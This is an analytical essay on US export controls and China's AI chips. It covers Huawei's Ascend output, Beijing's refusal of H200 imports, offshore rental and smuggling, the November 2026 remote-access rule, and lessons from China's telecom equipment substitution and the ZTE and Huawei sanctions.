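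The figure for Chinese HBM looks too high. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not named the supplier. CXMT may have delivered small quantities of earlier types. If none of those 240,000 chips were produced, Huawei's total would fall to about 760,000 H200 equivalents.

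Published estimates for Huawei differ widely, partly because they count different things. According to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. A 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 910Cs, roughly half of Epoch AI's total. The 750,000 950PRs would explain most of the gap if the earlier plan left them out. Estimates also depend on how much memory Huawei smuggled, which Epoch AI had to infer from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

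Shipments give a rough check on the 1.5 million figure. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to the market researcher IDC. To reach 1.5 million for the year, it would have to make over 900,000 in the second half, which is possible only if production is still speeding up. Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up.

Huawei's output is about 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power under either estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed two million Huawei chips in 2026, which it called very aggressive, and still arrived at 4 percent. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips come to slightly less. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the Chinese industry's computing power, which implies an industry total of about 1.1 million H200 equivalents.

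The following year could be worse for Huawei. Once its stockpile of foreign memory is gone, it will depend on Chinese or smuggled memory. Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, and without chips like the 950PR, Huawei would produce only about 1 million H200 equivalents a year by 2028.

### Share of chips and share of computing power

Chinese chips made up more than 60 percent of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026). IDC put Nvidia's share at 34 percent, or 678,000 chips, and Huawei's at 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent.

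TrendForce forecast that Nvidia and AMD's combined share of the Chinese market would fall to 10 percent in 2026, according to *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia* (MPAK, 2026). CSIS reported that TrendForce had earlier expected Chinese firms to hold only half the market.

IDC's figure for Nvidia is hard to explain. Based on its accounts, Nvidia sold fewer than 33,000 H200s to China by late July, and its H20 sales there fell to almost nothing after Washington halted exports in April 2025. The other 645,000 chips in IDC's count could be weaker graphics cards, older stock that dealers still held, or smuggled chips. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included the banned B200 and B300.

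The domestic share of China's computing power depends heavily on which chips Nvidia shipped. IDC counted about 2 million chips in total, so the 60 percent that came from Chinese firms was about 1.2 million. At Epoch AI's average for 2026, Huawei's 572,000 chips were equivalent to about 335,000 H200s. If the other 630,000 Chinese chips matched the H20, as Alibaba claims one of its own does, they would add the equivalent of about 105,000 H200s, for a total of 440,000. The domestic share of computing power would then be about 80 percent if Nvidia's 678,000 chips were no better than the H20, 39 percent if they averaged an H200, and 16 percent if they were all B300s. Nvidia's shipments were probably a mixture, so the 60 percent share by number is a poor guide to who supplies most of the computing power.

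### Running models and training them

Huawei designed the two versions of the 950 for different stages of running a model. The 950PR is for prefill, when the chip first processes the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT is better suited to decoding, when the chip then writes the answer piece by piece and has to read the model's weights from memory again for every piece.

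For decoding, a 950DT is a reasonable substitute for an H200, but Huawei can make few of them. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on eight H200s, which together can read 38.4 terabytes a second, so one pass that uses all the weights takes 26 milliseconds. The same pass takes 31 milliseconds on eight 950DTs with 144 gigabytes each, and 78 on eight 950PRs. Real systems serve many users in each pass, and many models use only some of their weights at a time, but the three chips still rank in the same order.

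Training is harder than inference to move to Chinese chips because it depends more on software and fast connections between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

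Ascend chips can train large models, as Huawei showed in 2025 when it trained its own Pangu Ultra on about 8,000 of them. But Huawei wrote the software and could adapt the model to the hardware, which made its task much easier than DeepSeek's. Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced Chinese models in July 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). MERICS noted that even Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, has said that imports of advanced chips can ease the pressure on AI research.

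The R2 failure may not predict how the 950 will perform. Huawei gave the 950 hardware support for the style of programming that CUDA uses, which should make it easier to move CUDA software to the chip. Huawei can also improve CANN as outside developers use it and report problems, as Nvidia did with CUDA. Epoch AI thinks this could work, but found that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

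### What refusal costs

In 2026, Chinese factories supplied computing power equal to about 1.1 million H200s, and at most 120,000 H200s entered China legally, for a total of about 1.22 million. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would have raised the total to 1.82 million, so by refusing them China added about 33 percent less computing power than it could have.

This estimate assumes that the uncertain figure of 600,000 is correct and that software gets as much out of a Chinese chip as out of an H200. It leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The table shows the estimate with one assumption changed at a time.

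| Assumption | Computing power added (H200 equivalents) | Share lost by holding back 600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.22 million | 33% |
| Huawei gets no Chinese HBM in 2026 | 1.07 million | 36% |
| Count memory bandwidth, not arithmetic | 1.12 million | 35% |
| Chinese chips do 60% as much real work as their specifications suggest | 0.78 million | 43% |
| Add IDC's Nvidia chips at H20 speed | 1.45 million | 29% |
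| Add IDC's Nvidia chips at H200 speed | 2.58 million | 19% |

The last two rows double IDC's first-half count to estimate the full year. Even the lowest result is a large loss for a country short of computing power. Beijing also turned down more chips than the stockpile holds, since US rules would have allowed just under a million H200s. China would have added about 2.1 million H200 equivalents if it had imported all of them, and it gave up about 42 percent of that.

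Part of the loss is only a delay, because officials could still release the chips. If an H200 is useful for four years, each month in a warehouse wastes about 2 percent of its working life. For 600,000 chips at $27,000 each, the waste is about $340 million a month.

Huawei gained few sales in return. It was already selling everything it could make, and HBM would have limited its output whether or not ByteDance had H200s. Importing H200s would have added to China's total computing power. They could have displaced Chinese chips one for one only if Chinese factories had unsold stock, and in 2026 there was a shortage. D, the value of a protected home market in the earlier model, was therefore small in 2026 if it counts only lost orders.

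The case for refusal therefore depends on the shortage pushing developers to adapt their models to CANN. A lab with enough H200s has no reason to spend months on that work, and without it the Ascend 960 will be harder to use when it arrives. The value of this work is very uncertain. It would have to be worth more than a third of a year's computing power to justify keeping out all 600,000 chips. Beijing could also have admitted some of them for training while still pushing companies to run their models on Ascends.

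## Offshore rental and smuggling after the border closes

Keeping out the H200 reduced China's new computing power by less than the estimated third, because the estimate excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use without Beijing's import approval. They rent some of these chips in foreign data centres, often in South-East Asia. Others reach the mainland without the licence that US law requires.

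### Renting abroad

A developer using a rented cluster sends its data and code to the data centre, starts the training run over the internet and downloads the finished weights. A trillion one-byte weights take a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit line. The chips need very fast connections to each other but not to the developer, so an engineer in Hangzhou can train a model on a cluster in Malaysia about as well as on one in the next building.

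For years, US law allowed a Malaysian company to buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a Chinese developer that was not allowed to buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By February 2026, Tang and Tran were calling remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that export controls had shut out.

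Some Chinese companies rent through intermediaries. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a blog post by Introl, which sells data-centre services, reports that the Chinese firm INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

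A Chinese group could also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary. US rules have required a licence for such sales since November 2023. Suppliers had some reason to doubt that the requirement still applied after May 2025, when the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2026 the Bureau stated that the 2023 requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States, Quartz (2026) reported. Hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone to subsidiaries by then, according to BTW Media's *US closes Nvidia AI chip overseas loophole*, but nobody has published a count. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the Bureau let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

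### Smuggling

The best-known intermediary, Megaspeed of Singapore, rents computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere to Chinese companies. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly totaled $12 billion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026) describes a $7.5 billion gap in the chip figures that suggests other intermediaries were involved too.

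Trade statistics are the clearest public evidence of smuggling. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a dealer sends a Taiwanese server to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy SemiAnalysis.

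Ordinary servers, which China may import freely, account for part of the gap. But the average server price on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes rose to between $350,000 and $450,000 in 2026, and normally only servers full of AI chips cost that much. Nanos and colleagues estimate the visible trade at $11 billion or more for the year, and believe that chips re-exported from the United States are the largest source.

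These servers must have passed through Chinese customs, since China has a record of them. Either officials let in Nvidia servers that lacked a US licence in the same year they kept out licensed H200s, or importers misdescribed what was inside.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China over the years. The estimate excludes the weaker chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis sells the model behind the figure, so few outsiders can check it.

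### How many chips

The estimates are in dollars, gigawatts and chips, so comparing them requires assumptions. The table is based on a price of $50,000 a chip, an eighth of the price of a $400,000 server, and on three-year rental contracts at $3 an hour. The gigawatt conversion uses 1.4 kilowatts for an H200 and 2.2 for a B300, including their share of servers and cooling.

| Supply | Reported size | Rough number of Nvidia chips | Main doubt |
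|---|---|---|---|
| Rental business delayed or cancelled after the November rule | $12.58 billion | 160,000 | May include non-Chinese customers and chips not yet installed |
| Chinese subsidiaries abroad, to May 2026 | Possibly hundreds of thousands of chips | Hundreds of thousands | No published count |
| Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia | $12 billion | 240,000 | Unclear how many it rented out and how many went to China |
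| Smuggled in 2026, from trade data | $11 billion | 220,000 | Some may be ordinary servers |
| Smuggled in all years | 1.5 gigawatts | 700,000 to 1.1 million | Rests on a private model |

The rental figure comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes the consultancy's data. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice.

Even so, smuggling looks larger than the legal trade. The 2026 figure of 220,000 smuggled chips is nearly twice the 120,000 H200s that Beijing let in, and many of the smuggled chips are probably faster. They could explain at most about a third of the 645,000 Nvidia chips in IDC's first-half count that Nvidia's accounts do not cover.

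The smuggled stock would equal about 1.1 million H200s in computing power if the chips were all H200s, and about 2.3 million if they were all B300s. Chinese factories would need one to two years to make that much computing power at the 2026 output Epoch AI estimates. Other estimates of that output are much lower. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that a million H200s would be about four times what China could make in the year. On that basis, the smuggled stock equals at least four years of domestic production.

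### What renting does to leverage

Access to foreign chips abroad makes refusal at home cheaper. In the invented example from earlier, unlimited imports were worth 100 to the country, and its government would accept a condition costing up to 30 to get them. Suppose its companies can already get 60 of that 100 by renting. Imports then add only 40, and the most the government would give is:

C = 40 − 30 − 40 = −30

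It would refuse the chips even without conditions. While rental remained open, then, Washington could expect to get very little for permitting H200 sales.

Renting gives Washington a different kind of leverage because a service, unlike a chip already sold, is easy to end. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) argued for keeping remote access partly for this reason in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*. They wrote that American officials could watch what Chinese labs were doing and cut them off almost instantly, and that China would have slightly less motive to use its own chips. The ability to monitor users and cut them off also makes rental the natural way to offer conditional access.

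In practice the monitoring has been poor. An operator can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and heavy traffic between chips suggests a training run, but the operator cannot easily tell what the customer is training. Washington also has to know who the customer is, and an intermediary can hide that. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and in late 2026 was still trying to establish what had happened to its chips.

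Ending remote access also uses up a government's leverage, because it hurts the renters once and then leaves the government with nothing more to take away from them.

### The November 2026 rule

The House of Representatives voted in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, but the bill had not become law when the administration issued its own rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on 19 November.

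Its first part covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP) across all the chips involved. Officials decide applications case by case.

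If a data centre takes on Chinese customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence then. Splitting a large cluster between buildings does not avoid the rule, because sites that share work and data over a network as a single system count together as "linked data centres". Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions.

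The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses videos or products for each user. ByteDance could therefore keep large numbers of foreign chips for TikTok's recommendations. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption works only if the operator checks how the chips are used.

The second part requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, though companies with American parents are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Shipments already on their way had until 21 December. The Bureau also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

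Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so there is no export for the Bureau to license.

### What the threshold allows

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H200's TPP of 15,832 gives 757.96. A data centre can therefore rent 757 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence, and the 758th puts it over the limit. The number is smaller for newer chips:

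| Chip | TPP | Most chips below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 85 |

Each of these clusters can do about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 4.2 years at that speed, and longer in practice. DeepSeek's V3 cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200, was 2.7 times the threshold. The limit therefore rules out training a leading model in one place.

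The threshold is much less of an obstacle to running a model than to training one. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs eight H200s, so 757 chips, roughly the threshold, can hold 94 copies. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s in each of ten unconnected data centres and serve users from all 7,000. If it linked the sites to train a model, the combined cluster would be about nine times the threshold. This explains why SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train at home and run their models overseas.

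Beijing approved H200 imports for training and steered companies towards domestic chips for inference, but the American rule makes inference the easiest stage to run on rented Nvidia hardware. Chinese limits on sending personal data abroad will keep some inference in China, though they are not a problem for companies with many foreign users.

### Nvidia's own limits

Nvidia began restricting its customers before the rule appeared. In early November it told data-centre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to companies from outside China, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026) adds that sales staff passed on the requirement orally and that it applied to customers worldwide.

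This limit was loose enough that an operator with 20,000 B300s could have rented 9,800 of them to Chinese companies, about 44 times the threshold that Washington set two weeks later. Nvidia may have wanted mainly to show that it was not equipping data centres built for Chinese tenants.

By 26 November some sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order.

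These refusals go further than the rule requires, since it allows small rentals and offers licences for larger ones. A seller that cannot be sure who uses a data centre risks prosecution if it guesses wrong, and it has plenty of other buyers. Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia later in November, but Congress continued to investigate its business in China and South-East Asia, according to The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026).

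### Objections from industry, Malaysia and China

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". If those assertions hold, operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could face penalties for business they thought was legal. The firm also advises companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites before the 19 January 2027 deadline.

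Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis objected to the whole approach and preferred controls on chipmaking equipment. Days before the rule, they warned that badly designed limits on remote access would cost American companies revenue and make Chinese labs publish less of the open research that American start-ups use. Their case depends on Washington being able to see who rents the chips, and the Megaspeed affair makes that doubtful.

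Malaysia has the most to lose among host countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and some planned projects depend on Chinese demand. About half of the financing deals for new data centres had stopped even before the rule came out, according to bankers cited in Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). The American exemption makes this worse for local operators, who must wait for licences while Microsoft and Google need none.

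The Malaysian government has nevertheless told operators to comply. It asked Washington to clarify the requirements so that it could notify 117 approved projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The government is also considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. Such a law would give officials much of the information that Washington and Kuala Lumpur lacked about Megaspeed.

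China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The warning is weak evidence that Beijing valued rented chips, because the ministry objects to most American controls. But countermeasures could do real damage to Nvidia and many other American technology companies, which rely on Chinese suppliers.

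### Whether the rule restores leverage

Closing the rental market should make imports more valuable to China again. In the invented example, they would once more be worth 100, and the government would again give up to 30 for them. But the rule also shows how quickly Washington can end a service that it has permitted for years. If Beijing raised its estimate of the chance of a cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9, the result would be:

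C = 100 − 30 − (0.9 × 80) = −2

Washington would then have made foreign chips scarcer without making Beijing any readier to pay for them.

The licences give Washington something new to trade, since officials can approve or refuse each data centre. Politics may well influence those decisions. The Bureau stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". On the day the rule came out, President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Beijing might bargain for licences, but it would also expect to lose them in the next dispute.

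Chinese chips cannot replace the rented ones soon, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. According to Leong, labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot already have more money than they can spend on computing power. The rule will therefore worsen the shortage at first, which gives developers a stronger reason to adapt their training software to Huawei's chips, as Beijing hopes.

Beijing could ease the shortage by admitting the H200s in Hong Kong. But Nvidia probably still owned many of them when it stopped shipping to China, so some may no longer be available.

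Several kinds of data would help to separate these outcomes after the February deadline:

| Data | If Washington is gaining leverage | If demand is moving to Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese approvals of H200 imports | Rise | Stay low |
| Applications for rental licences | Many, with Beijing's support | Few |
| Chips that Chinese labs report using for training | Mostly Nvidia | More Ascends |
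| Waiting times and prices for Ascends | Little change | Rise |

Huawei's total sales would be a poor guide, because memory limits them whatever the demand.

A third possibility is that the chips move to mainland China, which could show up in trade data. Data-centre operators that signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia hardware, and mainland buyers pay far more than the official price. If the value of AI servers going from Malaysia to China rises in early 2027, the rule will have moved chips from data centres that Washington could in principle monitor to ones it cannot.

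## Telecoms, where substitution succeeded

China has already replaced foreign suppliers of one strategic technology. In the early 1980s it imported its digital telephone exchanges, and in 2021 Chinese companies won 94 percent of one of the country's largest 5G tenders. Huawei and ZTE now sell telecoms equipment around the world. But for most of this period they relied on American chips, or on chips made abroad with American technology. The US government used this dependence against ZTE in 2018 and against Huawei from 2019. ZTE accepted American terms within two months. Huawei lost most of its phone business and rebuilt part of it with Chinese chips.

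### Learning to make telephone exchanges

China installed its first digital exchange, a Fujitsu machine from Japan, in Fuzhou in 1982. Over the following years it bought eight incompatible systems from seven countries. To make some of the equipment domestically, a state company and the Belgian subsidiary of the American group ITT set up a joint venture, Shanghai Bell, in 1984. The foreign partner gained a favoured position in a fast-growing market, and in return Chinese engineers learned how to build and maintain a modern exchange.

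That knowledge spread beyond the joint venture. In 1991 a team at a military engineering institute in Zhengzhou completed a Chinese exchange, the HJD-04. Huawei, which had started in 1987 as a reseller of exchanges made in Hong Kong, introduced its own large exchange a few years later. It sold first to small towns and rural areas, where foreign companies had little interest in competing, and moved into the cities as its equipment improved.

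The buyers of telecom equipment were all state-owned, first the local telephone bureaus and later China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. In the mid-1990s the government ended tariff exemptions for imported exchanges and urged the bureaus to buy Chinese ones. State ownership made this easier to enforce than the government's recent guidance on chips to ByteDance and Alibaba, which are private companies.

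### A protected 3G network

Chinese companies were slower to catch up in mobile networks. Ericsson, Motorola, Nokia and Siemens supplied most of the country's 2G equipment in the 1990s. For 3G, state-owned Datang developed a Chinese standard, TD-SCDMA, with help from Siemens. TD-SCDMA sends and receives on the same frequency at alternating times, whereas the main European standard uses a separate frequency for each direction. The International Telecommunication Union accepted TD-SCDMA as one of the world's 3G standards in 2000.

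The government delayed 3G licences until January 2009 because Datang's standard, TD-SCDMA, was not ready for a national network. This was more than seven years after the first 3G service opened in Japan. The government assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the largest operator. Few foreign companies had invested in equipment for a standard that only China used, so ZTE and Datang won most of the early orders.

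This left China Mobile with fewer and slower handsets to offer than its competitors, and Chinese press estimates put its spending on the 3G network at around 200 billion yuan. Within five years it was building a 4G network to replace it. Its 4G standard, TD-LTE, divides time between sending and receiving, as the 3G standard did, but foreign companies helped to develop it and sold equipment for it. Chinese manufacturers thus had several years of protected orders and could then export equipment built to the new standard.

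### What was left for Ericsson and Nokia

European suppliers recovered temporarily when China opened its 4G network to foreign equipment. Ericsson, Nokia and Alcatel-Lucent, which Nokia later bought, together won about a third of China Mobile's first large 4G tender in 2013. Their share fell sharply with 5G. In 2021 China Mobile and China Broadcasting Network ordered 480,397 base stations, and Counterpoint Research calculated that Huawei, ZTE and Datang won 94.1 percent of them. The same year, Ericsson won 3 percent of a joint order from China Telecom and China Unicom, and Nokia won none of it, according to The Hindu's *Ericsson wins 5G radio contracts in China*.

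| Network | Foreign share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2G, 1990s | Most | All operators |
| 3G, from 2007 | Small | China Mobile's TD-SCDMA network only |
| 4G, 2013 | About 33% | China Mobile's first large tender |
| 5G, 2020 | 11% | China Mobile tender, Ericsson only |
| 5G, 2021 | 6% | China Mobile and China Broadcasting Network |
| 5G, 2021 | 3% | China Telecom and China Unicom, Ericsson only |
| All telecoms equipment, 2024 | 4% | Dell'Oro estimate for Ericsson and Nokia |

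The last figure, 12 percent for 2020, comes from TelecomLead's *China’s New Telecom Guidelines Hurt Nokia and Ericsson*. IEEE ComSoc's *China’s telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson* reports that Tommi Uitto, then head of Nokia's mobile networks business, put the share at 3 percent in September 2025 and expected China to exclude both companies on security grounds. Nokia's 2025 revenue in Greater China was €913 million, 42 percent of its 2018 level.

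Politics affected the 2021 results. Sweden had banned Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in October 2020, and Ericsson warned that it would lose business in China because of the ban. TelecomTV's *Ericsson takes a hit in China Mobile’s latest 5G contract awards* reported that Ericsson's share of China Mobile's orders then fell from 11 to 2 percent. Nokia, whose home country had no such ban, won 4 percent. Retaliation can explain why Ericsson did worse than Nokia, but not why the two together won so little. By then Chinese operators could get everything they needed from Huawei and ZTE, so punishing Ericsson did them almost no harm.

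### ZTE in 2018

The 2018 American action against ZTE is the clearest case of a supplier trading access for a change in conduct. In 2017, ZTE admitted to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and paid $892 million in penalties. As part of that settlement, the Commerce Department suspended an order banning ZTE from receiving any American exports. ZTE promised to discipline the employees responsible but instead paid them bonuses and made false statements about it to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which activated the ban on 15 April 2018.

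The order barred American companies from supplying ZTE with not only advanced chips but also off-the-shelf components and commercial software, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). In early May, less than four weeks after the order, ZTE announced that it had ceased its main operations.

Reuters reported at the time that American parts made up an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's equipment. But its products could not work without them, because the American parts included Qualcomm's phone processors and specialised chips for base stations and optical networks. ZTE was like the hypothetical chip factory that buys half its machines from Chinese makers but cannot print a circuit without ASML.

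On 13 May President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, overriding American law-enforcement and intelligence officials, as Thompson Hine (2018) recounts. The Commerce Department and ZTE agreed terms in early June:

- ZTE would pay $1 billion and place another $400 million in an American escrow account, which it would forfeit if it broke the agreement.
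- It would replace its board and senior management.
- It would pay for a team of compliance specialists, chosen by the Bureau and answerable to it, for ten years.
- It would undergo audits and publish the export classification of its products.
- The Bureau would suspend a new ten-year ban for as long as ZTE complied.

The $1.4 billion was about twice ZTE's 2017 profit. The Bureau's order, published on GovInfo, sets the civil penalty at $1.761 billion, which appears to include $361 million that ZTE had paid under the earlier settlement. Washington lifted the ban on 13 July 2018, after 89 days, once ZTE had deposited the escrow money. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan that year.

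In the earlier bargaining model, A was close to the value of the whole company, because ZTE had no business without American parts. ZTE could therefore accept very harsh conditions and still be better off. The settlement also dealt with the timing problem that Drezner identified in offers of rewards. ZTE had to pay before it regained access, and Washington could take the escrowed money and activate the suspended ban if the company later cheated. Officials could check each promise fairly easily, because they could see the money arrive and the directors leave, and their own appointees worked inside the company.

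Much of this would be hard to repeat. ZTE was a single company that had broken American law, and the conditions required little of China's government. Xi had asked for leniency, so neither side had to present the deal as a Chinese surrender. The agreement made ZTE follow American export rules without limiting what it could develop. Many in Congress thought even these terms were too generous. The Senate voted for a bill that would have restored the ban, but the final version left that provision out.

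### Huawei after 2019

The Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List on 16 May 2019, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. New Huawei phones lost Google's apps, which hurt sales abroad. But the listing did not stop most foreign companies from supplying chips, so TSMC kept making Huawei's phone processors. The department also issued temporary licences for some transactions, and Huawei built up large stocks of components. Its revenue grew by 19 percent in 2019.

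In May 2020 the Bureau extended its foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Washington licensed Qualcomm to sell Huawei 4G phone chips, but Huawei could not make competitive 5G phones. It sold its budget brand, Honor, in November 2020. Its phone shipments fell from 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021.

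Huawei's annual reports show how long the damage lasted:

| Year | Total revenue (billion yuan) | Consumer devices (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 859 | 467 |
| 2020 | 891 | 483 |
| 2021 | 637 | 243 |
| 2022 | 642 | 214 |
| 2023 | 704 | 251 |
| 2024 | 862 | 339 |

The network business did much better, losing only about 7 percent of its revenue in 2021. Base stations need far fewer chips than hundreds of millions of phones do, so Huawei's stockpile lasted longer, and Chinese state-owned operators kept ordering.

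In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds. TechInsights took it apart and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. Huawei had taken almost three years to replace TSMC, and the new processor used a less advanced process than the 5-nanometre one TSMC had used for Huawei's 2020 processor. The Financial Times reported in early 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for its most advanced processes and that the share of its chips that worked was less than a third of TSMC's.

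Huawei never made a deal like ZTE's, partly because it had better alternatives. It designed its own processors, had more money, and had sixteen months to stockpile between its listing and the loss of TSMC. But American officials never offered it comparable terms either. They considered Huawei itself a security threat, so no fine or change of management would have satisfied them. It is therefore hard to tell from Huawei's refusal to concede what it would have given up for access to TSMC.

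### What substitution cost

If Huawei's revenue had stayed at its 2020 level, it would have earned about 720 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) more from 2021 to 2024. This is only a rough measure of the cost. It includes revenue that Honor went on to earn as a separate company, but leaves out the growth Huawei might otherwise have had and what the state spent on SMIC and its suppliers.

Huawei's leaders now describe the sanctions as a benefit. Xu Zhijun, a chairman of the company, said they had unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry, according to *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China's massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026). The founder, Ren Zhengfei, asked the New York Times to pass on Huawei's thanks to Trump, according to *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026). Both men have an interest in convincing Washington that its controls don't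 work. They are partly right, because when Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier, SMIC gained a large customer that had no alternative. But Huawei also had to use worse chips for years, and it still cannot make enough of them.

Substitution took much longer in telecoms. Huawei's foreign orders first exceeded its domestic ones in 2005, some 23 years after the Fujitsu exchange arrived in Fuzhou, and Chinese companies took another 16 years to reduce the Europeans to a few percent of the Chinese market. They did this while they could still buy the best foreign chips. Replacing those chips is harder, and Huawei began doing so in earnest only after 2019.

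### Huawei as a supplier of AI chips

The last stage in telecoms was export. Huawei began selling abroad in the late 1990s, offering low prices and, later, loans from Chinese state banks. In 2025 it led the world market for mobile core networks, the central systems that route calls and data. Huawei, Ericsson and ZTE together had 70.9 percent of that market, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia’s 2025 Mobile Core Network Leaders*.

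Huawei now wants to do the same with AI chips, as part of a campaign backed by Beijing to export Chinese technology. So far it has sold almost none abroad:

| Date | Customer | Quantity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Buyers in Malaysia | About 3,000 Ascends | No known sale |
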